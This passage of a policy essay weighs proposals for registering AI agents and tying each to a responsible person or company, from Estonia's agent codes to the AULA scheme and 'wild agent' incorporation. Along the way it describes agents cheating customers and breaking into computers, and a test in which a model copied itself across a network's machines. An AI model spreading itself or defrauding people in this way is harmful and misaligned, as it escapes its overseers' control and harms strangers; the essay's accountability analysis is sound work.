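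Estonia has one of the most specific proposals. On November 12, 2026, its cabinet approved a bill that would let people register a unique "agent code", as Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI*. A shared register would link each code to a person, so that the authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the government had first planned to let companies register too, and to let each person register several agents, but it narrowed the plan to individuals with one agent each. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) argues that the plan only extends the country's existing system for delegating authority online, in response to headlines announcing that Estonia would give AI agents legal rights.

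The IT company Cybernetica, which helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and called the draft potentially dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, pointed out that registration alone doesn't make an agent secure. The agent would also need to be able to prove its identity and sign about as securely as a person can with a national ID card. If the named person has to pay for what her agent does, a thief who copied a weakly protected code could leave her liable for a stranger's agent.

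Vietnam may go further. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a draft law, presented to the National Assembly in October 2026, that would give software an electronic identity, which officials could link to the software's owner or lawful manager.

The EU's AI Act requires registration only for high-risk AI, such as software for screening job applicants. Companies that provide these systems must register themselves and the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties until at least December 2027. An agent that sells office supplies probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway. Even if it did, the database would name the company that provides the system, but K's customers need to know who is using it.

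Singapore's guidance comes closer to what those customers need. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, recommends that organizations give each agent a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent can't answer for anything in court, so someone still has to trace the chain up to a person or company. The framework assumes an organization that keeps a central list of its agents, and K's owner doesn't want to be one. It is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

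In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued joint guidelines on agents. The registration plans are tentative. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, officials are to "explore" platforms that would manage agents' digital identities and hold information about their developers and deployment. In sensitive sectors, regulators can require filings, testing and recalls. Lower-risk uses, such as office work, would rely mostly on self-assessment and the platforms' own rules.

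The United States has a concept paper and a bill. The paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), outlines a project at the standards agency NIST to help organizations identify their agents and control what they may do. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST writes standards, so it can't order K's owner to register. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Such a registry would help careful buyers even if the law still allowed unlisted agents to trade.

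### The case for a named party

Arbel and colleagues quote the law professor Jack Balkin, who thinks the main question is how to divide rights and duties "among human beings" when AI systems cause harm. If he is right, every victim needs to find a human or a company, and recording who that is beforehand is cheaper than searching afterward. Even with investigators, the firm has only a 30% chance of finding K's owner, whereas an accurate register would give it the name in minutes.

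Another argument for naming someone is that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. Whether this works depends on what the named party owes. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $260,000 of damage to strangers, and a $1,000 safety check would halve that chance. The check is worth doing because it prevents $1,300 of expected harm. An owner who would have to pay for the damage has a good reason to do the check, but a hired contact who owes nothing or an owner with no assets does not.

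Ordinary liability rules can discourage care. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal had. *Law at the Speed of AI* summarizes Kolt's worry that an operator could therefore avoid liability by failing to control its AI. Strict liability removes this incentive because the operator can no longer use its lack of supervision as a defense.

A named human also gives victims someone to contact, which is useful even if that person has no money. Victims can ask the person to switch the agent off, correct a false statement or preserve the logs. If the MJ Rathbun agent had listed a contact, Scott Shambaugh could have written to its operator on the first day instead of waiting six days for them to come forward.

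Knowing who answers for an agent doesn't settle what they are liable for, however. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The dispute is about whether the company's safeguards were adequate, not about whom to sue. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. A rule that names only the person who deploys an agent would leave those gaps open, and developers might use it to argue that the deployer had agreed to answer for the agent instead.

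These arguments also don't show that *every* agent needs a named party. Suppose registering a million agents costs $20 each per year, or $20 million in total, and a hundred victims a year are in the firm's position. If registration raised each victim's chance of finding an owner with $100,000 from 30% to 100%, the victims would recover an extra $7 million a year in total. Registration would cost almost three times that. If only the 200,000 agents that take payments had to register, the cost would fall to $4 million, and most of the benefit to cheated customers would remain. These figures are invented and leave out any fraud that the register prevents, but they show why it matters which agents the rule covers.

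### When the sponsor vanishes or denies control

Leibo and colleagues argue that requiring every AI to have a human or corporate sponsor is not enough. They distinguish an owner, who may sell, change or destroy the agent, from a guardian, who has a duty to manage its affairs, much as a board of directors does for a company. Either may deny having controlled or foreseen what the agent did. If an owner's denial succeeds, the owner keeps the profits while strangers bear the risk. And if the sponsor dies or hides behind a decentralized network, the victim has no one to sue. They therefore want a default legal status for the agent itself.

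Their point about denial is a good objection to a contact-only rule, because the victim would still have to prove fault, but it fails against strict liability. A German car keeper, for example, can't avoid paying by showing that she never expected the brakes to fail. A written record of what the agent was allowed to do would also help. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a person who has set an agent's limits in advance can't credibly claim later that she never considered them. But the paper acknowledges that courts ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and a document the defendant wrote herself doesn't decide that.

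Requiring owners to renew their agents' registrations every month would help with some sponsors who vanish. If K's owner died, K could go on trading for at most a month before marketplaces started turning it away. K could cheat several customers in that time, but the owner's estate could remain liable for what K did that month.

Expiry works badly for an agent that many people depend on. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that settles disputes so reliably that people keep using it after its owner dies. If its registration lapsed, its users would lose the service mid-case. A court could appoint a temporary manager, as courts do for some failing companies, or the users could nominate a new principal of record. Either solution would keep a human or company responsible without making the agent a legal person.

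The objection is right that a sponsor rule does little about agents whose owners never registered them. But a default legal status wouldn't do much more, because it adds no money to K's wallet.

### Stand-ins, privacy and agents that never register

A dishonest owner who has to name someone can pay another person to be named. If a person with no savings lends her name for $500, a strict-liability rule gives the firm a $300,000 claim against someone who can't pay it, while the real owner loses only $500. Leibo and colleagues worry about this market in human credentials.

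Estonia's limit of one agent per person would make stand-ins more expensive. An operator who wanted a hundred keys would need a hundred people, at a cost of $50,000. But the limit would also stop an honest person from using one agent for her shopping and another for her business, so it probably can't last if agents become as common as email accounts. Compulsory insurance is a better defense, because an insurer that may have to pay has a reason to check who really runs the agent. Legislators could also borrow from the German rule for cars and make whoever runs an agent liable along with the person on the register.

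Privacy is a more serious problem for honest people. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what identification means for the people they act for. An agent may look for a divorce lawyer in the morning and a cancer specialist in the afternoon. If it shows both the same code, and the code leads to a named person, companies that share their records can learn things about her that she has told no one. A register that many officials can search also makes it easy for a government to find out who is behind an agent that criticizes it.

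Most of this danger comes from showing the name to everyone, which accountability doesn't require. Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers would keep the lawyer and the specialist from matching their records, and drone registration already hides the owner's name from the public. The government or a registrar would still know the name, though, and someone could steal the list. A good way to limit the harm is to require a principal of record only when an agent takes other people's money or does something else that could cause them a large loss, which would keep agents that only read and search out of the register.

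The usual response to an agent that never registers is to refuse it service. Banks have begun to do a crude version of this by blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI*, explained that banks have no agreed way to verify an agent or what its customer authorized, and don't know who is liable when something goes wrong. Blocking every agent protects the bank but also keeps out honest customers' agents. A register would let the bank admit those agents and refuse the rest.

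Refusing unregistered keys works only if almost every business does it, because K needs just one customer who doesn't check. Suppose K approaches ten businesses, and each has a 90% chance of refusing an unregistered key. The chance that at least one accepts is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If each has a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts falls to about 10%. Leaving the check to customers is unlikely to be enough. Checks by a few large payment companies or stablecoin issuers could do more, though payments in ether would bypass them.

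Refusing to rent computing to unregistered agents doesn't stop an agent that steals it. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself onto all eight machines of a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made breaking in trivial, so the test doesn't show that the model could spread across well-defended computers. An agent running on stolen computing would still have trouble selling supplies to customers who check whether it is registered. Refusal therefore protects people who deal with agents better than it protects strangers such as the retired teacher.

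### AULA: registration before the agent acts

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, sets out the most detailed plan for a principal of record. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, would tie every agent that does anything consequential to a human or company. The plan works roughly as follows:

1. Before the agent starts work, the person or company responsible registers it. A founding document records who created it and with what authority.
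2. That person or company also signs instructions that software can read, such as a limit of $50,000 per contract.
3. Before each important action, a separate program compares the action with those instructions. It allows the action, blocks it or asks a human.
4. Each copy or subagent gets its own entry under the agent that created it, with no more authority than its parent. Canceling the parent's authority cancels theirs too.
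5. Other businesses ask the agent for a valid credential and refuse to deal with it if it has none.

The public part of the register wouldn't contain names, and the registrar would be independent of the companies that make or use agents. Businesses could adopt the scheme by contract, without waiting for legislation.

Under AULA, an agent can't get a credential if its deployer has died, dissolved, become anonymous or never existed as a legal person. The paper calls these orphan agents, and they can't enter the part of the economy that checks for credentials. This is better than checking K's signature alone, because a valid signature would come with a responsible party and a spending limit.

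By the paper's own account, the benefit grows with the share of agents that people register, and the scheme can't stop an agent from breaking into a computer. The paper also leaves open how a recorded set of instructions would affect the responsible party's liability to strangers, or how it would fit with strict liability. AULA therefore mainly helps to find the responsible party and prove what the agent had permission to do, and someone still has to decide what that party owes. Simulations to test whether the scheme reduces harm were still running when the paper appeared.

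The same paper describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for three levels of registration. Basic registration would give an agent only an identifier. Standard registration would add its function, its responsible deployer and the data it may use, and would give the deployer some legal protection in return. Full registration would add a procedure for resolving disputes and a bond, which would help the firm most. The legal protection would need careful limits, because too much would give deployers the liability shield that worries opponents of AI personhood.

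### Boddy and colleagues on collars and wild agents

Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and his colleagues would treat agents with principals differently from those without. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), they sort agents by danger and ownership, on the model of medieval English animal law, and call those without owners wild. Weinstock and his Harvard colleagues also sort agents this way.

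An agent with a principal would wear a "digital collar", an identification system that shows what the agent can do and who is responsible for it. An agent with no identifiable principal could become a company instead. To access the open network, the company would need assets or insurance to pay for any harm it caused. Boddy and colleagues think wild agents might choose to incorporate if that were their only way to get network access, which they call "self-domestication".

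Leibo and colleagues suggest something similar. Some agents could use keys derived from a human's or company's credential. Whether another agent should get an independent credential would depend on its capacity to take responsibility, for instance whether it had money to pay for damage.

This answers the sponsor objection better than a ban on ownerless agents, because it gives those agents a lawful way to keep operating and requires them to hold money to compensate their victims. But it depends heavily on the network restrictions, and internet providers can't easily tell an agent on a home computer from the person who lives there. If K can get online without a collar or a company, it has little reason to pay for insurance.

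The choice between the two routes also creates a loophole. Suppose an owner with $2 million can either name herself as K's owner and risk all of it, or pretend that K is ownerless and buy the minimum insurance of, say, $100,000. Unless the law keeps her fully liable if someone later finds her, the second route is a cheap way to limit her losses. The minimum also has to be high enough for the agent's business, and the abstract doesn't give a figure.

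### Key K under three rules

Suppose first that K needed only a contact point before it could trade, and that its owner hired a commercial one for $100 a year. The firm sends its court papers there and asks who the customer is. If there is a 60% chance that the contact's file has the owner's real name, and a 30% chance that investigators find her when it doesn't, the firm has a 72% chance of finding her. She has $100,000 besides the wallet, so the firm can expect to recover $40,000 plus 0.72 × $100,000, or $112,000. Today it can expect $70,000. The requirement would cost honest sellers very little. If K has no owner, the contact can tell the firm who used to pay the bill, which may lead to an estate.

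Under a strict-liability rule, how much the firm recovers depends on who signed up to answer for K. If the owner registered in her own name, the firm recovers $140,000, all that she and K have. Strict liability hardly changes her debt, because she already owed the contract price. If a penniless stand-in registered, the firm is no better off than it would be with only a contact point. If a well-capitalized company guaranteed K for $2,600 a year, the firm recovers the full $300,000.

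The teacher gains more from strict liability than the firm does. She no longer has to prove that anyone was careless, but she still has to show that K's agent broke into her laptop.

Under Boddy and colleagues' scheme, a collar naming the owner would also get the firm $140,000. If K had no owner and had incorporated with $300,000 in accessible assets, the firm could recover everything. Insurance would be less reliable, because it usually excludes fraud. The firm could do better buying from an ownerless agent than from one whose owner has modest means. That is a good reason to require assets or a bond for collared agents too.

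| Rule | How K registered | What the firm can expect to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Contact only | Commercial contact, 60% chance of a true name on file | $112,000 |
| Strict liability | Owner with $100,000 | $140,000 |
| Strict liability | Guarantor with enough capital | $300,000 |
| Boddy and colleagues | Collar naming the same owner | $140,000 |
| Boddy and colleagues | Ownerless company with $300,000 in assets | $300,000 |
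| Any of the three | K never registered and the firm paid anyway | $70,000 |

Under any of the three rules, the firm could have refused to pay an unregistered seller and kept its $300,000. If the law also barred customers who knowingly paid unregistered agents from claiming on a compensation fund, the firm would have more reason to check whether the seller was registered.
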